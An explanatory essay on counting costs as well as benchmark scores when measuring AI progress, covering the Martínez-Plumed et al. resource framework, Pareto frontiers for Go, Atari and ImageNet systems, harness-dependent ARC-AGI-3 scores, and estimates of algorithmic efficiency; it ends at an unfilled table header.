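# The neglected dimensions of AI progress: counting costs as well as benchmark scores

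## What a benchmark score leaves out

The "neglected dimensions" of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are the costs of building and using AI systems, including data, computing, software, human labour and waiting time. The phrase comes from a 2018 paper by six researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and Oxford. People who track AI progress mostly track test scores, and the researchers wanted them to track these costs as well.

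A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, a system identifies handwritten digits in images, and its score is the share it gets wrong. For board games, the usual score is an Elo rating, which is also used to rank human chess players. To show progress, people plot each new system's score by date and look at the trend in the best scores.

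Such charts are easy to read, but they leave out a lot. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew one for MNIST in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. It shows a cluster of systems from after 2014 with error rates worse than the human level, which earlier systems had already reached. Some of these later systems may have been wasted effort, but a system that makes a few more mistakes while running on a phone battery would land in the same cluster. The chart has no axis to distinguish them, so both look like wasted effort if only the score counts.

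Two kinds of expense matter here, training and inference. Training builds a model by having a computer work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit. Inference is running the finished model on a task. Both use compute, the amount of calculation, which specialists often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The developer pays for training up front, but inference costs money each time someone uses the model. OpenAI, for instance, charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million that come back, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A developer can get a better score by spending more on either, by training a better model or by letting the same model calculate for longer on each question.

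### One model, two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It also scored 70.3% on the same benchmark with different software around the model. The technology journalist Faisal (2026) reports both scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so a model loses marks for wasted actions even if it finishes the level.

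To play a game, a language model needs a program, called a harness, that shows it the board, passes its moves back, and determines how much of the past it sees. The same model can get a very different score in a different harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The "provider adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness.

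The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. In the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%.

The adapter's history helps explain what it contributes. In July 2026 OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of only 7.8%. They found in the game logs that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The engineers turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*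 (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score.

The 30-point difference measures the effect of switching harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra. The full score can't be neatly divided into 70 points for the model and 30 for the software, because the standard harness is also software that somebody designed, and it takes away earlier reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep in view and that they rely on. The 100% score alone doesn't show how much switching harnesses changes the result.

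The headline score also leaves out cost. ARC Prize published the cost of each run for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The best run on the standard harness used the maximum reasoning setting, scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. The best run with the adapter scored higher, at 99.9%, and cost less, at $18,817. On the standard harness, the "low" reasoning setting scored only 17.5% but cost $38,166, presumably because a model that reasons more early on wastes fewer moves later. These figures exclude what OpenAI spent developing the adapter's features.

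### Four complaints about chasing scores

Most of this case fits the four complaints that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made about the field's habits in 2018, though they had not yet seen a case like it.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first point out that a benchmark's tasks may represent the real problem badly. Their example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. (If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?) Researchers came to see that the challenge captures only part of commonsense reasoning. ARC Prize acknowledges a similar limit in its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals and so lack the open-endedness of the real world. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues worry more deeply that most benchmarks do little to encourage basic science, since a better theory of why a method works doesn't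 move anyone up a leaderboard.

Once a benchmark becomes a target, researchers have a reason to tune their systems to it at the expense of everything else those systems might do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, explains that the foundation reports record scores only on tasks it has kept out of public view, to reduce the risk that developers have tuned to the test items or that the items have leaked into training data. Secret tasks stop a system from memorising answers, but developers can still build one that is good at ARC puzzles and nothing else. The winner of the 2026 contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for the winner a year before, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries in general as purpose-built. That is a huge improvement at ARC-AGI-2, but the scores don't show how much of it would carry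 over to other kinds of problem.

Scoring generality directly would be the obvious fix, but there is no agreed way to do it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a measure isn't really general if nearly all its weight falls on a few tasks. Weighting every possible task equally doesn't work either, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

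The third complaint is about reproducibility. In AI the word used to mean little more than sharing code and data so that others could get the same result. The 2018 paper sets a higher standard, that others can vary the conditions or apply the method to a new problem and still find that it works. One remedy it mentions is the "open leaderboard", where entrants upload their code and rivals may modify it. The ARC contest comes close to this, since all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is much less open. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, but the adapter keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves, and ARC Prize itself cannot see that reasoning. An outsider can do little more than pay to run the test again, for as long as OpenAI offers the model.

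The remaining complaint is that benchmark scores leave out the resources used. A translation program's higher score doesn't show whether each translation became cheaper or faster, or whether the gain came from a better idea or from more data, faster chips and more people labelling examples. The six researchers concede that hardware progress is hard to separate from software progress, and suggest that it may be more useful to measure the whole job from end to end, including the time it takes. They also point out that observers disagree about which inputs are acceptable. Some regard a huge dataset or a lot of built-in knowledge as close to cheating, but the researchers say this depends mostly on what the resource costs.

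Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In November 2026 it gave OpenAI's smaller model GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points, on par with GPT-6 Astra from September. A chart of record scores would show no progress between the two, but GPT-6.2 Sol does each task for about 15% of what GPT-6 Astra cost. For a firm with a million documents to process, the release of GPT-6.2 Sol may well matter more than that of GPT-6 Astra.

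People can disagree about which costs to count. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted. It also calculated the price of electricity equivalent to the energy a brain uses over the same time, which was 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less. Whether a person or a machine plays these games more cheaply could depend entirely on which figure one uses.

The field has made progress on this fourth complaint since 2018. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis now plot scores against cost per task. Their charts show the cost of running a model but still leave out what the developer spent on training, data and staff.

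### Where the idea came from

Little of this was new in 2018, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge. By their summary, Peter Turney's 2002 list of the costs of teaching a program to sort things into categories included wrong answers, measuring each case's attributes (with a blood test, say), collecting and labelling the cases, computing, and the human work of preparing the data. Turney's list belongs to a field called cost-sensitive learning, where researchers judge a classifier by how much its mistakes cost instead of how many it makes. Missing a tumour, for example, should count for more than a false alarm. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose to do for AI as a whole what this field had done for classifiers, and hope to launch "cost-sensitive AI".

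*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) is a closer precursor. Miles Brundage, one of the paper's six co-authors, was then at Arizona State University. He argued that it makes little sense to speak of a single state of the art. Running a vision program on an ordinary home computer is a different achievement from running it on the world's largest cluster, and for some purposes the weaker result on the home computer is the relevant one. He proposed speaking of "states of the art" and specifying the hardware, data and human help behind each.

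Brundage gave particular attention to how much human help a result required. Other things being equal, he counted a result as greater progress if it took less human fine-tuning, and greater still if a non-expert could do that work instead of a graduate student. DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN impressed people partly because nobody had to readjust its settings for each game. A system that could match humans at anything might still matter little to the economy if experts had to spend months adapting it to every new use. Brundage proposed a research programme and left most of the measuring to others.

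In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, collected published benchmark results in its AI Progress Measurement Project, and the first AI Index report included similar summaries. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite both as examples of the focus on scores that they want to change. They also use the EFF's data for their MNIST chart and for most of their list of Atari-playing systems.

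Two of the paper's authors, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, study how to evaluate AI at the Universitat Politècnica de València. The other four were at institutes that worked on the long-term dangers of technology: Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Brundage and Allan Dafoe at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their June 2018 paper has two case studies, DeepMind's board-game programs and the Atari players.

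In July 2022 they issued a revision under a new title, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*. It adds two case studies, on the image-recognition contest ImageNet and on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. It keeps the four complaints but drops the Winograd example. The emphasis shifted from finding new ways to measure success in AI, which the authors had hoped for in 2018, to estimating how widely society would use a system and with what effect.

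In both versions, they argue that a system's performance is a poor stand-in for its scientific or social value, because it leaves out the costs, financial or otherwise, to whoever uses the system or builds on it. They think a field that rewards only performance will probably put too much effort into breaking records and too little into systems that need less compute or data, or that others can reuse. They want more benchmarks, with the costs to eventual users included.

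*Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* also addresses an objection that researchers are likely to raise, that reporting all these extra numbers is a burden and may do more harm than good. The authors partly agree, but reply that fairness was also neglected a few years earlier and now has a wide range of technical measures. Reporting the cost of running a model, at least, seems manageable. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings in two harnesses and published a score and a price for each of the twelve combinations.

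## The framework and its case studies

In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed eight resources to count when assessing an AI system. They define a resource as anything someone must spend or give up to develop or use the system. In 2022, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* added two more, model size ("load") and energy.

| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements, examples, queries | A self-driving car needs live traffic information |
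| Knowledge | Rules and preferences that people supply | A spam filter needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is |
| Software | The main program and everything it relies on | A planning program calls on other people's code libraries |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone may need radar instead of a camera |
| Manipulation | Human intervention | Someone recalibrates a robot by hand |
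| Computation | Processor use | A simple classifier compares each new case with every stored one |
| Network | Communication | Delivery drones need a connection |
| Time | Calendar time that extra staff can't shorten | An assistant needs weeks of data to find weekly patterns |
| Load (2022) | Size of the model | An image classifier takes up 40 megabytes |
| Energy (2022) | Power to build or run the system | A voice assistant draws 0.4 watts when idle |

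Fairness, privacy and transparency aren't on the list. The paper treats them more as matters of trust and ethics than of cost, but says an analyst could include them.

The categories overlap. Image labels, for example, are data produced by human work, so the expense could go in either row. According to the paper, this does no harm as long as the analyst identifies every resource. That is true for a checklist, but not for adding up costs. The price of rented computing normally includes electricity, so an analyst who subtracts both a compute bill and an energy bill counts the same electricity twice.

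### From a list to a total

For one user with consistent preferences, the framework can reduce everything to a single number, the utility U(ψ, r). Here ψ (psi) is the system's performance, which can be one score or several, and r is the list of resource amounts. Utility rises with performance and falls with costs. In the simplest case the two parts separate:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

B(ψ) is the benefit from that level of performance. For each resource x, Cₓ converts the amount used, rₓ, into a cost, and Σ adds up those costs. A firm could measure all of this in dollars, with B as revenue. The paper claims only that this form works in some cases. It fails for a live interpreter that translates perfectly but lags by a minute, because the value of its accuracy depends on the delay.

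The system cost is the one-time cost of conceiving and producing the system. An application cost is what each further user, use or new task adds. The total cost is the system cost plus all the application costs.

Suppose system A costs $1 million to build and $100 per user, and system B costs $3 million to build and $10 per user. With 10,000 users, A costs $2 million in total and B costs $3.1 million. B costs $2 million more to build but saves $90 per user, so its total cost is lower beyond about 22,200 users. At a million users, A costs $101 per user and B costs $13.

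The framework reflects generality in the average cost per user. Early speech recognisers needed hours of customisation for each user, and later ones didn't. Making a system general may cost more up front, but the developer can spread that cost over everyone who uses it. With enough users, the average cost per user approaches the application cost.

Some costs fall on outsiders. An automated call centre saves a company wages but takes up its customers' time and tries their patience. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include such costs in their diagram of a system's life cycle, along with the skills people may lose when they depend on navigation software, but none of their case-study plots has an axis for them. A company's utility function would also omit these costs unless something forced the company to pay for them, so an analyst would have to work out the customers' utility separately.

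### The Pareto frontier

In the framework, a receiver is anyone who will use or build on a system, and different receivers want different things. A large technology company might pay for much more compute to get a modest speed-up, but a student with one graphics card wouldn't.

Even when receivers disagree about priorities, some systems are worse than others. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto frontier. A receiver who cares only about the dimensions on the chart should choose from the frontier.

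Whether a straight line can join two points on the frontier depends on how the resources behind them combine. Take two programs that learn Atari games, one of which uses more compute and scores higher. A lab can train one program on half of the games and the other on the rest. Its average score and average compute per game are then halfway between those of the two programs, so the points along the line are real options. Go is a single game, so the training can't be split this way. A lab could toss a coin before each match to decide which of two programs plays, and get halfway performance on average, but it would have to train both programs, so the frontier for Go has to run in steps.

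Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recognise three kinds of progress:

- **Moving the frontier.** A system scores higher, or needs less of some resource, in a region that a known group of receivers cares about.
- **Flexibility just below the frontier.** Users can adjust one system to trade performance against cost, instead of combining several.
- **Diversity just below the frontier.** A system works very differently from the leaders and might move the frontier later if their approach stalls. Atari players that use planning or genetic programming (which evolves programs by mutation and selection) are the paper's examples.

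The diversity criterion is the loosest. The paper doesn't define how different a system has to be, or how close to the frontier, so one could use this criterion to defend almost any system behind the frontier.

### Go

The first case study covers five DeepMind programs. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee played the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without data from human games, and AlphaZero used a similar method to learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

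The authors compare the programs on Elo rating, compute and human input, which they measure by the Elo rating of the players each program learned from. To put different chips on one scale, they count one second-generation TPU (Google's AI chip) as three first-generation TPUs, 36 graphics processors (GPUs) or 180 ordinary processors (CPUs).

The 2018 text puts AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero on the frontier. The 2022 text keeps AlphaGo Zero, adds AlphaGo Master, and drops AlphaGo Lee because AlphaGo Zero plays better with less compute and no human input. AlphaZero is off the frontier in both. According to the paper, people saw it as a breakthrough because of its generality, but generality isn't one of the axes.

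The framework's formula for total cost could have included the cost of adapting a system to new games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings for each. A new game therefore requires another training run, whereas adapting a conventional chess engine takes significant human effort. AlphaZero could well be on the frontier in a chart of the total cost of mastering all three games.

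The compute axis has a more serious problem. These programs learn largely by playing against themselves, but *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* leaves out the compute for those games because some of DeepMind's papers don't state it clearly. According to its own appendix, self-play took most of the effort for AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. If three first-generation TPUs count as one second-generation TPU, self-play took about 96% of the compute.

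Counting the resources used in training could easily change the frontier. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, and Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times that long. AlphaZero also won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero might need little enough training to join the frontier, and AlphaGo Lee might return to it, but the published Go frontier isn't reliable enough to settle either question.

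Later progress in Go was partly a reduction in cost. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* roughly estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computing cost $10 million. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang said that in 2020 the open-source project KataGo cut the compute needed to train a really strong Go program from scratch 40-fold. Jang wasn't certain that KataGo was stronger than DeepMind's programs, but it would extend the frontier even if it were somewhat weaker.

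### Atari, with the workers counted

The Atari programs learn old console games from screen images. Researchers scale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and a human expert gets 100, then often take the median across games. According to both versions of the framework paper, the REACTOR variants, ES FF and Best Linear dominate the frontier. REACTOR is a DeepMind system, ES FF is OpenAI's "evolution strategies" method, and Best Linear is a much simpler method from 2012.

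The 2022 appendix contradicts this for Best Linear. It lists Best Linear with a score of 14.04 using 17 CPU-days, and ES with a score of 40.18 using 0.0416 CPU-days. Best Linear can't be on the frontier, because ES scores higher with less compute.

The ES figure is also wrong as a measure of compute, because it is just one hour of training expressed as a fraction of a day. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained for about an hour per game on 720 CPUs at once, which makes 30 CPU-days. They say this took about as much neural-network computation as a one-day run of an earlier method, A3C, but in the appendix ES appears to use only 1/24 as much compute as that run.

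The appendix appears to make the same mistake for other systems that used several machines. *The Reactor* (Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) describes training on ten worker machines and a server that held the shared network, which took under two days, or four days for the longer "500M" version. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives 16 CPU cores for A3C. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) gives a training time of about ten days on one GPU for DeepMind's Rainbow. The appendix usually counts a GPU as five CPUs, which would make 50 CPU-days, but it lists 40.

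| System | Score in appendix | CPU-days in appendix | Machines and time | Recounted CPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, one-day run | 78.53 | 1 | 16 cores, 1 day | 16 |
| Best Linear | 14.04 | 17 | 1 CPU, 17 days | 17 |
| REACTOR | 185.95 | 2 | 11 machines, under 2 days | up to 22 |
| ES | 40.18 | 0.0416 | 720 CPUs, 1 hour | 30 |
| REACTOR 500M | 291.74 | 4 | 11 machines, 4 days | 44 |
| Rainbow | 232.46 | 40 | 1 GPU, 10 days | 50 |

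With the appendix's original figures, the frontier runs from ES through REACTOR to REACTOR 500M. No system dominates A3C's one-day run, but it falls below the straight line from ES to REACTOR. After the recount, ES drops out because REACTOR scores more than four times as high with less compute. The new frontier runs from A3C's one-day run through REACTOR to REACTOR 500M. Best Linear misses it by one CPU-day. Without A3C, Best Linear would use the least compute of any system and return to the frontier.

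The top end is also uncertain because the sources disagree on REACTOR 500M's score. The appendix gives 291.74, but Gruslys and colleagues report a median equivalent to 230, against 231 for Rainbow. At 230, whether REACTOR 500M is on the frontier depends on the exchange rate between GPUs and CPUs. Rainbow dominates it at 40 CPU-days, but both are on the frontier if Rainbow took 50.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The appendix covers 50 games for Best Linear, 51 for ES, 54 for Rainbow and 57 for REACTOR and A3C. The A3C score comes from "human starts", where play begins partway through a human expert's game, while the scores for ES, REACTOR and Rainbow come from games that begin with a random number of idle moves. Hessel and colleagues measured a median score for Rainbow of 223% after idle moves but 153% after human starts. Among the appendix's human-start results, Rainbow is dominated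 by REACTOR, which scores 154.42 to Rainbow's 144.96 with less than half the compute.

A CPU-day is also not a fixed unit, because a REACTOR "machine" may have more processing power than one of A3C's cores. Hessel and colleagues avoided comparisons across such different hardware. The straight lines on the Atari chart are also questionable, because they are valid only if each score is a mean across games. The appendix lists medians, and mixing two programs need not give a median halfway between theirs.

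Choosing which resource to plot can matter as much as calculating it correctly. One hour is the right figure for ES if a lab with 720 CPUs wants to know how long it has to wait. If data is scarce, Rainbow looks good, because it nearly ties with REACTOR 500M after 200 million frames of play instead of 500 million. But each extra axis gives a system another way to avoid being dominated. With all ten resources on the chart, nearly every system might be on the frontier, so the frontier would hardly narrow down a receiver's choice.

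Training time per game also leaves out much of the resources the research used. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) estimates that the published evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours, based on five runs of about five days on each of 57 games. This excludes tuning the system's settings. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) came close to the original median score with a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours on one GPU. Faster hardware may explain part of the reduction in time, but not the reduction in data.

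### ImageNet and voice assistants

In the ImageNet contest, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* covers 21 neural networks, whose developers reported compute in incompatible ways. Some gave training time, and others gave the number of operations needed to classify one image. The paper therefore uses another team's measurements, which were made under common conditions but covered only some of the networks. In a chart of those measurements, Inception variants, DenseNet and efficient networks such as MobileNet are at the frontier. Some of the later, less accurate networks were small ones designed for devices with little computing power.

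The paper has no frontier for Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, because the companies' documentation gave no usable figures for any of the relevant resources. An outside test with about 5,000 questions did show some progress in performance, with Alexa attempting about 20% of them in 2017 and over 50% in 2018. Outside reviewers had also measured the electricity the devices used at home, which cost less than a dollar a month. But the companies rarely disclosed their servers' electricity use, which could be far more important given the millions of users.

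### What researchers would have to report

The 2018 tables list hardware as unreported for every Go and Atari system. Yet Silver and colleagues state how many TPUs they used for AlphaZero, so the tables presumably count those under computation. Software and human intervention are missing for nearly all the Atari systems. Data, computation and performance are reported more often, but many of the computing times are estimates based on related work. The problem persists for newer models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the organisation has to estimate some entries in its database, including training compute, because developers often don't report them straightforwardly.

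Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend that benchmarks and competitions score more of the costs, or else give credit for all three kinds of progress. They also recommend that researchers report the whole range of trade-offs their method allows and the work needed to adapt it to a new problem or user. They think small labs could contribute by improving systems that need few resources. They also see the frontier as a possible warning of misuse, since more people with malicious aims can get hold of a powerful capability when it becomes very cheap.

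Besides the paper's comparison with fairness, the Atari case offers a practical answer to complaints about the reporting burden. Correcting the compute figures required little more than the number of machines and the hours per run, which the research teams had already published. Knowledge and software are harder to quantify because neither has an obvious unit, and requiring a number for each would probably lead researchers to make up many of them.

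## Training compute for a fixed result, and forecasts built on it

Forecasters noticed the framework, but most of them went on to measure only one of its resources, compute. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, cited the 2018 framework paper as work on indicators beyond performance. The citation is weak evidence that the idea had spread, because Brundage and Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the framework paper, had commented on drafts of the agenda.

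For the agenda, a dozen experts rated possible research questions from 1 to 5. The question of which indicators are most useful scored 4.1 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, both above average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already counted extrapolations of training compute, investment and algorithmic efficiency among the field's most significant forecasts.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop the framework, followed up on generality with Emilia Gómez in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021). They rated AI technologies on a nine-step scale from basic research to routine use. They plotted readiness against generality, with no axis for cost, and found that narrow technologies had reached the top levels while more general ones were still far from them.

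Training compute is easier to track than most of the framework's other resources because outsiders can estimate it as six times the product of a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens.

### Holding the result fixed

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by picking a level of performance and comparing how much training compute each method needs to reach it. A method that needs half as much compute as another is twice as efficient. On a Pareto chart, this means measuring how far the frontier has moved along the compute axis at a fixed score.

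In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how the training compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition had fallen. They found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the best ImageNet classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 15 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models, using published results for 231 of them. Their performance measure was loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. (Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) They started from a known scaling law:

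L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is a lower limit on the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so that a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. This gives each model an "effective compute", which is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If a lab uses four times as much compute and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows eightfold.

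"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Later work often gives the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 as a factor of 22,000, which doesn't quite fit that rate. Halving every 8 months gives a factor of 22,000 in 9.6 years and about 93,000 in eleven. A reduction of 22,000 over eleven years works out to a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 2.8 for halving every 8 months.

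Even at this speed, algorithms contributed less to progress than added compute and data did. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the paper, Epoch AI attributes 60–95% of the performance gains to more compute and data and 5–40% to new algorithms. It cautions that the two contributions are hard to separate because compute and algorithms improved at the same time.

Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since described a further weakness of the paper in an Epoch AI piece, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The paper's statistical model assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Ho calls Parker Whitfill's critique of this assumption potentially "devastating", because the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

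### Looking for the 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to find the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They compare methods by compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some result and a new one needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one 10¹⁷, the gain is 10. The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ for a larger training run.

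They began with ablations, swapping out one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, to see how much worse it got. Most of the components they tested reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so combining estimates for individual inventions can badly overstate their joint effect. Including published estimates for things they didn't test, such as better datasets, raises the total only to about 76.

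So most of the 22,000-fold gain is missing at small scale. To see whether it appears in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's loss, minus an assumed floor of 1.9, was proportional to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's was proportional to C^−0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower (better) one. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

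A Transformer with four components reverted to older versions had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the newer components seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale, which is how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. A 2020 recipe, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into model size. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increases model size and data in equal proportion. They calculate the gain from this change by assuming that developers followed each recipe in turn.

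At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gains are:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 |
| Everything else they count | 2.6 |
| Product, before rounding | 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, their shares must be calculated from logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Better data or many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

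I wouldn't put much weight on the exact total.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in all their sensitivity tests.

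### The same models, with and without progress

Their most important objection to earlier estimates concerns the choice of reference method. Suppose a lab trains a new model every year with more compute but always uses the same method, a "mixture of experts", which is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Every model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Because this gain stays the same from year to year, algorithmic progress is 0% a year.

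When the same models are compared with an LSTM, the gain rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the training runs grow. The lab is getting more out of an old invention by spending more on compute, and nobody has invented anything new in the meantime.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% describes how much compute someone still using LSTMs would need to keep up. A lab that already uses Transformers can't expect its own methods to improve by 63% next year. Ho and colleagues had tested versions of their model in which the exponents could vary, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose, so their data couldn't rule out scale dependence.

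### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates from newer models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

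One critic replied that the result was mainly due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If one model uses far more compute than necessary to reach a score, the next model to reach it will seem to show a large gain in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure.

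Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Scher's estimate also excludes inference compute, although many of the newer models score higher partly because they calculate for longer on each question.

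### Better data

Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. This may be why their figure for data is higher than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work.

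In the framework's terms, better data replaces some of the cost of compute with the cost of collecting, filtering and writing the data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A chart of training compute shows the saving in compute but not this spending. It can also miss savings entirely, such as those from FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of a Transformer. FlashAttention reduces training time and energy use but not the number of operations, so it doesn't count as a gain in FLOP efficiency.

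The estimates look like this as yearly rates:

| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
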